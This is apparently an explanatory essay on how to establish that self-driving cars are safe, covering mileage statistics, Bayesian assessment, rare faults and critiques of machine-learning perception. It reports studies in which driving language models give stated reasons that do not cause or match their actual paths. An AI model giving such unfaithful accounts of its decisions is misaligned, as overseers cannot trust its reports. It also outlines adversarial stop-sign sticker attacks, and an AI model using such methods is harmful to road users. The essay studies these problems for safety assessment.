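| What the tester wants to show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
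| A 20 percent improvement on the human rate, detected 80 percent of the time | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock called these figures optimistic, partly because the calculations treated the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and not all crashes are reported.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones criticized the assumption of a 100-car fleet, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones had changed the question. A regulator can look back at a large fleet's record and see whether it was safe, but deciding whether to allow that fleet when only a few test cars exist is harder. Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but it drove most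 of them after regulators had let it carry passengers.

### The software results of 1993

Engineers had met this problem in aircraft software more than 20 years earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for about 114 years, to see one failure.

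Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers repeatedly test a program until it fails and then repair the fault. If the failure rate falls in a regular way, they can extend the trend to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. On that trend, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But the last of those faults would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

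The shortcut works better for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement would take about 16 months. The shortcut doesn't help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, or with self-driving cars, which also handle frequent inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record promises about the future. Suppose a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

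*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If the test is the only evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, it would need to have run for a billion already. Good reasons to trust the program from outside the test could justify expecting more.

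Littlewood and Strigini also considered the argument that a development method can be trusted because it has always worked before. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes in five projects, the chance of failure is still one in seven, far more than one in a billion. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because a new project is seldom just like the old ones.

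Neither paper set a universal limit on what engineers can prove. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that others had wrongly credited them with fixed numerical limits. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible, but these tests shifted some of the doubt to the test equipment and the program that checks each answer.

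The targets also differ between fields. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) gives a target of around one failure per 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks, which he says is currently impossible to achieve with AI components. Human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. His target is about 27 times stricter, even though many of the failures it counts would kill nobody.

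### Adding what engineers already know

The RAND calculation ignores what engineers learn from analysing a car's design and testing its parts before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the road test, and then updates it with the results.

A complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, is hard to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) used conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below some figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses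 the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

In a simplified example with an invented prior, an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, there is a 90 percent chance that the car's rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10 percent chance that it is just above the human rate. A car with the lower rate would have a 92 percent chance of driving 76 million miles without a death, and a car with the higher rate would have a 44 percent chance. If the car completes the distance without a death, the two possibilities have weights of 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. The first is 95 percent of the total, so the assessor is now 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than a human driver.

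The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Death-free miles needed for 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 524 million |
| 50 percent | 300 million |
| 80 percent | 159 million |
| 90 percent | 76 million |
| 95 percent | none |

An assessor who is already 95 percent confident before testing doesn't need a road test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. But someone still has to justify a starting confidence of even 90 percent, and an assessor working for the company has an incentive to choose a high number. Strigini, who helped develop these methods, wrote in 2025 that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving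 depends heavily on confidence before it.

The calculation also treats miles as independent trials. If a robotaxi drives the same ten-mile loop a thousand times, it covers 10,000 miles, but testers may learn little after the first hundred loops. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where assessors doubt this assumption.

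The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied software that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. In the paper's illustration, the software makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by failing to intervene. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish phantom braking from a missed pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when trying to use them cautiously.

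### Rare faults and the heavy tail

Two cars can both fail once per million miles on average and still have very different prospects. One might have a single fault that causes all its failures, while the other has a thousand faults that each cause a failure once per billion miles.

After 10 million miles, each car will have failed about ten times. The first car's engineers will have seen the same failure ten times, and repairing it reduces the failure rate to zero. The second car's engineers will probably have seen ten different failures, and repairing all ten reduces the rate by 1 percent.

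More test driving improves the second car very slowly. After 100 million miles, its engineers will have found about 95 of the thousand faults, so repairing those 95 would cut the failure rate by less than a tenth. It would take about 700 million miles to halve the rate and 2.3 billion to cut it by 90 percent, assuming every repair works and adds no new faults.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar comparison in his 2018 talk *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. Koopman worried that a developer who fixes each surprise as it turns up may never reach an acceptable failure rate, because so many others remain.

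There is evidence that conventional software can have a tail like this. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer than the last.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named a related problem the "curse of rarity": dangerous events are so infrequent in ordinary driving that most of the data contains almost no information about them. This affects training as well as testing, because a model learns little about situations it almost never sees. Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) that this rarity makes testing by mileage impractical even in simulation, unless the simulator produces dangerous events more often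 than real traffic does.

They also cited a study that seems to point the other way. It found that more than 90 percent of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This agrees with the accident investigations, which mostly involved ordinary parts of driving. But an ordinary scene can trigger a rare fault in the software, as the articulated bus did. Most driving also takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes could too, even if unusual conditions were riskier per mile. If unusual conditions made up 5 percent of the miles and 10 percent of the crashes, they would be about twice as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones. The finding is a good reason to test routine driving thoroughly, but it doesn't show that the tail is short.

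### How conditions multiply

One reason to expect a long tail is that ordinary conditions combine in so many ways. Suppose a test planner describes a scene using nine features:

| Feature | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Weather | 5 |
| Light | 4 |
| Road surface | 4 |
| Type of road | 6 |
| Density of traffic | 3 |
| Speed of the car | 5 |
| Type of other road user | 8 |
| What that road user is doing | 6 |
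| How much of that road user is hidden | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 1,036,800 combinations. Running all of them at a minute each would take 720 days. Adding the type and movement of a second road user multiplies the total by 48, to almost 50 million, and raises the testing time to nearly 95 years. Each combination is also only a rough description, since a pedestrian can step out a tenth of a second earlier or later.

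A planner can instead cover every pair of options at least once. The minimum is 48 tests, because the eight types of road user and six movements form 48 pairs. But these tests can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as Kuhn's example of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Department of Defense, concluded that the combinations are too many and too varied to test even a representative sample. The number alone doesn't rule out sampling. Pollsters can learn about a country of millions by interviewing a thousand people, because they have a reasonable idea of how to choose a representative group. The harder problem, which the study also raises, is that nobody is likely to know how often each combination occurs in use. Testing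 on real roads avoids this problem by sampling real traffic, but the sample covers only the traffic in that place at that time.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Engineers can still estimate how much of the tail remains unseen. Alan Turing devised a method for this during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. To calculate the Good-Turing estimate, engineers sort a log of events into kinds, then divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. The result is roughly the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

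Here is an invented log of 20 surprises from 100,000 miles of test driving:

| Kind of surprise | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Double-parked van blocking the view | 6 |
| Cyclist riding through a red light | 4 |
| Branch in the road | 3 |
| Loose dog | 2 |
| Mattress in the lane | 1 |
| Horse and rider | 1 |
| Parade float | 1 |
| Fallen traffic light | 1 |
| Burst water main | 1 |

Five kinds of surprise appear only once among the 20 events in the log, so the chance that the next surprise will be a new kind is about 5/20, or 25 percent. This estimate comes from treating each event in turn as the next surprise and checking whether the other 19 include another of its kind. The mattress and four other events have no match, so each would have been new. With a surprise every 5,000 miles, the car should meet a new kind about once every 20,000 miles.

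The estimate also distinguishes between the two cars with equal failure rates. If the first car has failed ten times from the same fault, no kind of failure has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If the second has had ten different failures, each has occurred once, so the estimate is 100 percent. Both figures are rough with so few events, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no new kinds of failure remain.

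The estimate depends on how the engineers sort the log. If they merged the mattress and the branch into "object in the road", four kinds of event would have been seen once, and the estimate would fall to 20 percent although the car had not changed. A loose dog and a burst water main also have equal weight in the estimate, so it doesn't indicate how dangerous the next new event will be.

### When the software changes

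Every calculation so far assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers update their software often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Under a strict reading, a company would have to drive all 275 million miles on a single version, which would take more than two and a half years at the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo. If the company released new software every four weeks, each version would be driven only 8 million miles at that pace. Driving that far without a death would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 37 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 34 times the human rate.

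An update usually leaves most of the software unchanged, so discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict. But a small change can have effects far from where the engineers made it, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. Miles driven before the August 2025 release could not have revealed that fault, because the combination that caused it did not exist yet.

If an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an update has made the car unacceptably dangerous, no amount of driving on the old version can raise confidence in the new one above 90 percent. Only evidence about the update or the new version can do that. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to be confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

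Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much old evidence should count in a simpler case, where the car stays the same and the season changes. In their example, difficult conditions make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios. Adding them to 200 failure-free summer scenarios raises confidence that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000 from 84 to 90 percent. Further winter driving adds progressively less confidence, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse.

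Applying this framework to software updates remains future work. An update is probably harder to handle than a change of season, because the assessor can compare weather records for two seasons but has no equally simple way to measure whether a new version is at least as safe as the old one.

Another approach is to study the trend across updates. Zhao and colleagues applied the repair-and-extrapolate models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, counting how often human drivers took over from the software. They suggested that such models could help companies plan their testing. That is a much smaller claim than saying the models can predict deaths, and Butler and Finelli's objection still applies when the target is a very low failure rate.

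### Counting something more common than deaths

If deaths are too rare to count before release, testers could count something more frequent. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), written when the RAND report appeared, suggested counting crashes. Bishop read the report's graph as showing that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, he wrote, and driverless cars will still have them.

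This is a strong reply, and it would make pre-release testing practical. But it assumes that a crash in a self-driving car is about as likely to kill someone as a crash in a human-driven car. In the 2013 figures, there were about 174 reported crashes for every death. If self-driving cars had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill, they would look twice as safe by crash count but cause 50 percent more deaths.

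The ratio could easily be higher or lower. A self-driving car might avoid most of the high-speed crashes that drunk drivers cause. It might also fail in ways that make a crash worse, as the Cruise car did when it dragged a woman it had already hit. Seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians. Counting only crashes that cause serious injury would give a better estimate of deaths, but it would take more driving because such crashes are rarer.

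Near misses are even more common, so measuring their rate takes even less mileage. Using them assumes that the same faults cause near misses and crashes, in a fairly constant proportion, and that testers can recognise a near miss. If the software never detects a pedestrian, its log may not contain the near miss. And when a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to judge whether it would have hit something if it hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers can use a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened, but the answer depends on the model they use.

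A structured argument can reduce the test mileage needed by combining many kinds of evidence, such as design analysis, component tests, simulation and road driving. Sparrow and colleagues recommend this approach and give the example of explosives. The US military puts explosives into service after analyses estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure at below one in a million, which it could not establish by testing alone.

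Such an argument is sound only if it connects its parts correctly. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But the same conditions, such as heavy rain, may make a person hard for both sensors to detect. If the lidar misses a tenth of the pedestrians the camera misses, both will miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Strigini described the same effect in experiments where separate teams wrote versions of one program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

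The remaining possibility is to release cars gradually and collect the evidence in use. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn more. Salako and Muhammad describe later research that bases each stage of a release on how much failure-free driving the earlier stages can support. If cars have driven 10 million miles without a serious failure and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9 percent chance of one in the next million miles and a 50 percent chance in the next 10 million. A cautious company would therefore expand in small steps. People on the road during the early steps would still bear more of the risk than those who come later, which Strigini regards as an ethical question as well as a statistical one.

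## The criticism of computer-based reasoning, and the experiments behind it

Counting miles can show how often a car fails, but not why. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, argues that many failures happen because the software cannot reason about what its sensors do not show. If she is right, millions of miles on clear, well-marked roads are weak evidence of how a car will behave when something hides a sign or a lane line.

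### From lane keeping to judgement

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, begins with how people drive. As a situation becomes more uncertain, a driver moves from practised skill to rules, then knowledge, and finally expertise. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the first three levels in 1983, and Cummings later added expertise.

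| Level | What the driver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Acts almost automatically after practice | Keeping the car between clear lane lines |
| Rule | Recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign |
| Knowledge | Uses a mental model built from experience to make a plan | Working out that a half-hidden sign is a stop sign |
| Expertise | Relies on judgement and intuition where no rule clearly applies | Deciding what to do when several signs conflict |

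Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensor data alone. She argues that the upper levels need top-down reasoning, which uses context, expectation and general knowledge to fill in what the sensors do not show. For example, when snow covers part of a lane line, a driver infers from the visible parts where the rest must run. Drivers also recognise a stop sign half hidden by leaves, and stop.

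Cummings argues that machine learning supplies only bottom-up reasoning. A network learns from tens of thousands of pictures which patterns of edges go with the label "stop sign", but leaves or snow on a sign change the pattern. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of obscured signs. Cummings doubts that they can collect enough, because every new sensor or condition requires more data.

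She concludes that learned systems do well on sunny, well-marked roads and fail as uncertainty grows, so they should not run safety-critical equipment without significant human oversight. She believes adding hand-written rules to a network would not solve the problem, because neither approach can supply context or judgement.

Two years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Cummings argued that a probability estimate is not a judgement. A driver who can't tell whether a shape ahead is a bag or a dog can notice the doubt and slow down, but Cummings wrote that current models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough. This is in tension with her observation, in the same article, that self-driving cars stop when they can no longer resolve their uncertainty. The cars evidently have some measure of uncertainty, though it may be a poor one.

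In a Physics Today *Q&A* published in September 2026, she called neural networks "nondeterministic by design" and pointed out that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. She warned against putting such models in charge of weapons or inside nuclear reactors. The slides for her talk *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* extend the warning to all safety-critical systems.

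Her remark about nondeterminism needs a qualification, because a network that labels images normally gives the same answer for the same image. A chatbot's answers vary because a separate step picks at random among the likely next words. Some newer driving models also start each planned path from random noise, but engineers can repeat a run by reusing the same noise. On the road, a bigger obstacle to repeating a test is that no two camera images are quite the same.

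Cummings's argument depends most on the claim that machines supply only bottom-up reasoning, a claim that was too strong even in 2021. Engineers can build expectations into a car without making it reason. A detailed map can store the positions of a lane hidden by snow and a stop sign hidden by a branch, although it won't include a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning. Networks also learn to use context by themselves, and some classifiers can label a photograph correctly from the background after researchers have removed the object.

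Expectations can also do harm. The software in a Cruise robotaxi relied on its model of a bus over a correct lidar measurement, and it lacked a reliable way to determine when to discard that model.

One of her examples has a further weakness. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck slowly backed into a driverless shuttle whose software had no rule for the situation. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. But the shuttle could not drive in reverse, as Cummings notes, so even with better reasoning it could have done little beyond sounding a horn.

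### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

Cummings supported her argument with laboratory experiments on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a traffic light. The classifier first labelled images of each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints and was right 83 percent of the time. This was slightly better than its score on real photographs, so the artificial images were probably realistic enough for the test.

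The team then turned each object at random in any direction and moved it around the frame, nearer and farther away. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09 percent of these poses. In some cases, a turn of 8 to 10 degrees was enough to cause an error. The classifier was confident in many of its errors, and it gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with a probability of at least 70 percent.

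The 3 percent figure does not measure how often the classifier would err in driving, because many of the random poses put a fire truck on its roof or far from the camera, and the classifier did better on close objects. A wrong label can also be harmless, since a car that mistakes a fire truck for a school bus should still brake. But some strange poses do occur on roads, such as Cummings's example of a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident, when other vehicles need to recognise it.

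Of the misclassified poses that the team tried on other networks, 99.4 percent also fooled a second classifier, ResNet-50, and 75.5 percent fooled YOLOv3, a detector that finds objects within a scene. The 99.4 percent is less striking than it looks, because if ResNet-50 is also wrong about most poses, the two networks would share most of their errors by chance.

The team also tried to fix the problem by adding strange poses to the training pictures, but this did not help the network much with new objects of the same kind, such as a different model of school bus. That result supports Cummings's doubts about collecting more examples, although the team used only 30 objects and suggested that many more might work better.

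### Altered stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues set out to fool an image classifier. They knew its parameters and used them to calculate which changes to a stop sign would make it most likely to label the sign as "Speed Limit 45". They searched for changes that worked across many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and limited them to colours that a printer can reproduce and to a few patches that people would take for graffiti.

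With the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier mislabeled it as the speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

The researchers had built this classifier themselves, and it correctly classified 91 percent of the ordinary signs in its test set. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack did not work on standard object detectors. This matters because self-driving cars use detectors more commonly than classifiers, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

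Detectors have their own weaknesses, and Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes another approach, in which the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera and doesn't need to touch the sign.

These attacks give some evidence about how networks recognise things. Most people would see a stop sign with some graffiti on it, so the classifier must have relied on features that people ignore. The attacks are poor evidence of how often a car will misread a sign by accident, because ordinary graffiti is unlikely to form a pattern that fools the classifier.

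### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Strange poses are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Most photographs of buses show them upright, so a network's training data contains few overturned buses. The satellite model that was trained on Southern California and did worse on Northern California had a similar problem.

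Distribution shift can be present on a car's first day, whereas model drift develops later, when the relationship between the inputs and the correct outputs changes. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings gives the example of a fleet that moves to a city with different buses. As the surroundings change, a test that the car passed at launch gradually becomes less informative, even if the software stays the same.

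Unfamiliar inputs would be less dangerous if the network reported that it did not recognise them. Typical classifiers can't do this, because of the way they calculate confidence. The network gives each label a raw score *s*, and its last step turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^*s* / (sum of e^*s* over all labels)

Suppose a network can assign only the labels "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a picture of an overturned trailer produces scores of 6, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives "car" a probability of 98 percent. Because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent and no label means "something else", the 98 percent shows only that "car" scored much higher than the other two labels.

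Engineers can calibrate a network, which means adjusting it so that, for example, the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right nine times out of ten. The calibration holds for data similar to the data used for the adjustment. On unfamiliar data, the confidence figure may still be of some use. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the classifier's typical confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. A car could treat low confidence as a warning, but a threshold that caught most of the errors would also reject many correct answers.

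In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a false perception reaches the software that controls the car. In one of their examples, an insect on a rear camera appeared in a car's 360-degree view as a giant fly blocking the road. They simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights and inserted false information in about half of them.

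Missing vehicles, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and angle errors all raised the odds of a collision. A sixth kind of error, linear drift, brought vehicles closer together without a clear increase in collisions. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the results show how dangerous they are when they occur, but not how often real perception software makes them.

### Networks that score alike and fail differently

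Networks trained on the same data can respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every stop sign in a set of training pictures is both red and eight-sided. One network might learn to rely mainly on the colour and another on the shape. Both would correctly classify every held-out picture, since these come from the same source as the training pictures but are not used in training. If the sun has faded a sign to pale pink, only the network that relies on shape will recognise it.

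In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training task underspecified when it does not determine which of many equally good solutions the network will learn. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers that set each copy's starting parameters.

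| Pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9 percent | 0.1 percentage points |
| The same pictures, heavily pixelated | 19.7 percent | 2.4 percentage points |

The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures gave almost no indication of its score on pixelated ones. The team also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier that had learned from far more data. These copies did much better on pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5 percent, but their scores still varied about eight times as much as on ordinary pictures.

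They found the same problem in a medical system that checks for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies performed similarly on images from familiar types of camera but varied more on a type absent from their training data. The team compared two copies in detail for calibration, or how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The two were about equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

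When a company retrains its perception network, the new version can therefore match the old one's test score and still fail in different places, so part of the old version's safety record may not apply to it. Some copies in the experiment held up better than others, which is mildly encouraging. A company could train several, test them under stress and keep the best, though it would first have to think of the right stress test. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that choosing a copy this way need not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

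### AI in unfamiliar situations

The experiments on strange poses, altered stop signs and identically trained networks date from 2017 to 2020, and AI has changed a great deal since. In 2021 Cummings wrote that no form of AI could reproduce top-down reasoning to resolve uncertainty, which is now harder to defend as a general statement.

The best-known evidence comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Early language models solved almost none of the puzzles, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3 model had solved about three-quarters of them.

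Finding an unstated rule from a few examples goes beyond matching patterns to labels, but it is only part of what Cummings means by top-down reasoning. Unlike traffic, the puzzle grids also don't change while the model works. A wrong answer to a puzzle does little harm, so a model can get a high score with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a car.

### Driving models that state their reasons

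Some developers are now building models that put their reasoning into words while driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one. A language model uses the camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short explanation that links a decision to its cause, such as slowing down because of speed bumps. A second network then uses the images and the explanation to produce a path for about the next six seconds. In 2021 Cummings had called for an approach that could handle context and causes, which NVIDIA designed this model to do.

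The process takes 99 milliseconds. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.1 metres in that time, so reasoning in words is not necessarily too slow for city driving.

NVIDIA reports that in its own tests, the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. The gains were smaller in NVIDIA's tests on a broader set of driving data, where reasoning cut the planning error by about 7 percent in a version with three billion parameters and by less than 2 percent in one with half a billion.

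The paper also describes how models that learn only by imitating example explanations can cite causes that are not in the scene or give reasons that contradict their path. NVIDIA therefore added a second training stage that rewarded the model when its explanation matched its path. The company reports that this improved consistency by 37 percent.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated reasons in four such models affect where the car goes. They kept the images the same but rewrote the model's decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase that kept the same decision, to account for the effect of wording alone. For scale, they compared the result with the change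 caused by blanking the cameras. In a separate test, they checked whether each model's path went to the side named in its unedited reasoning.

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Paths that went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8 percent | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | None beyond the effect of a paraphrase | Too few cases to judge |
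| Alpamayo-R1 | 15 percent | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19 percent | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's explanations usually match its paths, but changing an explanation has little effect on the path. Most likely, both come from the same interpretation of the scene, and the explanation does not cause the action. A reader could usually tell from the explanation which way AutoVLA was about to go, but could not assume that a sound explanation had produced a sound path.

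The Alpamayo models show the opposite pattern. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path about two metres more than paraphrasing the decision did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. But the direction it gave predicted where its path ended no better than chance. It did no better than Alpamayo-R1, although Manalu and colleagues say that only version 1.5 had gone through the second stage of training.

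The coin-toss result may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left on a road curving right can still end up to the right of where it started.

When the researchers also erased an object from an image, the models' explanations stopped mentioning it. The explanations therefore did respond to the scene, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

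*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) similarly suggests that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Models trained without the reasoning had almost the same planning scores as models trained with it, but those trained without information about the car's own motion and route scored much lower.

### Causes, distractions and latent hazards

A model could also state its reasons faithfully but be wrong about what matters in the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes in Boston and Singapore. In the paper's example, a car approaches a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and another car parked on the right. The light affects the moving car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. Telling these apart is close to what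 Cummings means by top-down reasoning, because the pedestrian matters only for what they might do.

The best of the 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same underlying language model, scored 36.9 percent overall and 30.7 percent on latent hazards such as the waiting pedestrian. Scores below chance may be partly due to answers in the wrong format, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it. The 13 models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

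Chembu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths. Alpamayo-1.5 answered poorly but was fourth best at predicting the human driver's path. ORION answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and produced the worst paths. Driving in familiar situations apparently does not require the ability to answer questions about causes. The benchmark also required paths for altered scenes, such as the same scene with a red light, and most models either swerved too far or carried on as if nothing had changed.

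### Whether understanding matters for safety

These results can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model can plan good paths while answering questions badly, perhaps a regulator should ignore the answers and look at the driving. Cummings reports in IEEE Spectrum that proponents of self-driving cars argue roads will be safer the sooner software replaces human drivers. On this view, a car that kills fewer people is safer whether or not it understands anything. Few passengers mind that an aircraft's autopilot doesn't understand flight.

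Human drivers are also a weaker standard than Cummings's scheme suggests. In Physics Today, she describes an experiment in which people's brain activity dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes of a four-hour simulated drive, even though they were controlling the car. This is a problem for her recommendation of human oversight, since watching a machine is duller than driving.

Top-down reasoning also causes errors. Cummings illustrates human perception with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which most people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The same habit of filling gaps can lead a driver who expects an empty junction to look straight at a motorcyclist without noticing them and pull out.

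Cummings accepts part of this case. She wrote in her 2021 article that demanding perfection could limit the technology's benefits, and she saw a use for slow shuttles in protected areas.

Judging a fleet by outcomes is difficult mainly because somebody has to approve it long before it has driven far enough for anyone to measure its death rate. The decision therefore depends on using a limited set of tests to predict how the car will behave in untested situations. To make that prediction, an assessor needs some idea of how the system works, even if understanding has no value in itself.

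### Two claims that need separating

Cummings's criticism makes two claims, one about ability and one about prediction. The first is that machines cannot reason from context and expectation. Results on the ARC-AGI puzzles count against this as a claim about all AI, but it may still be true of many driving systems. Nobody has shown that a model can reason this way quickly and reliably enough to be trusted with a car.

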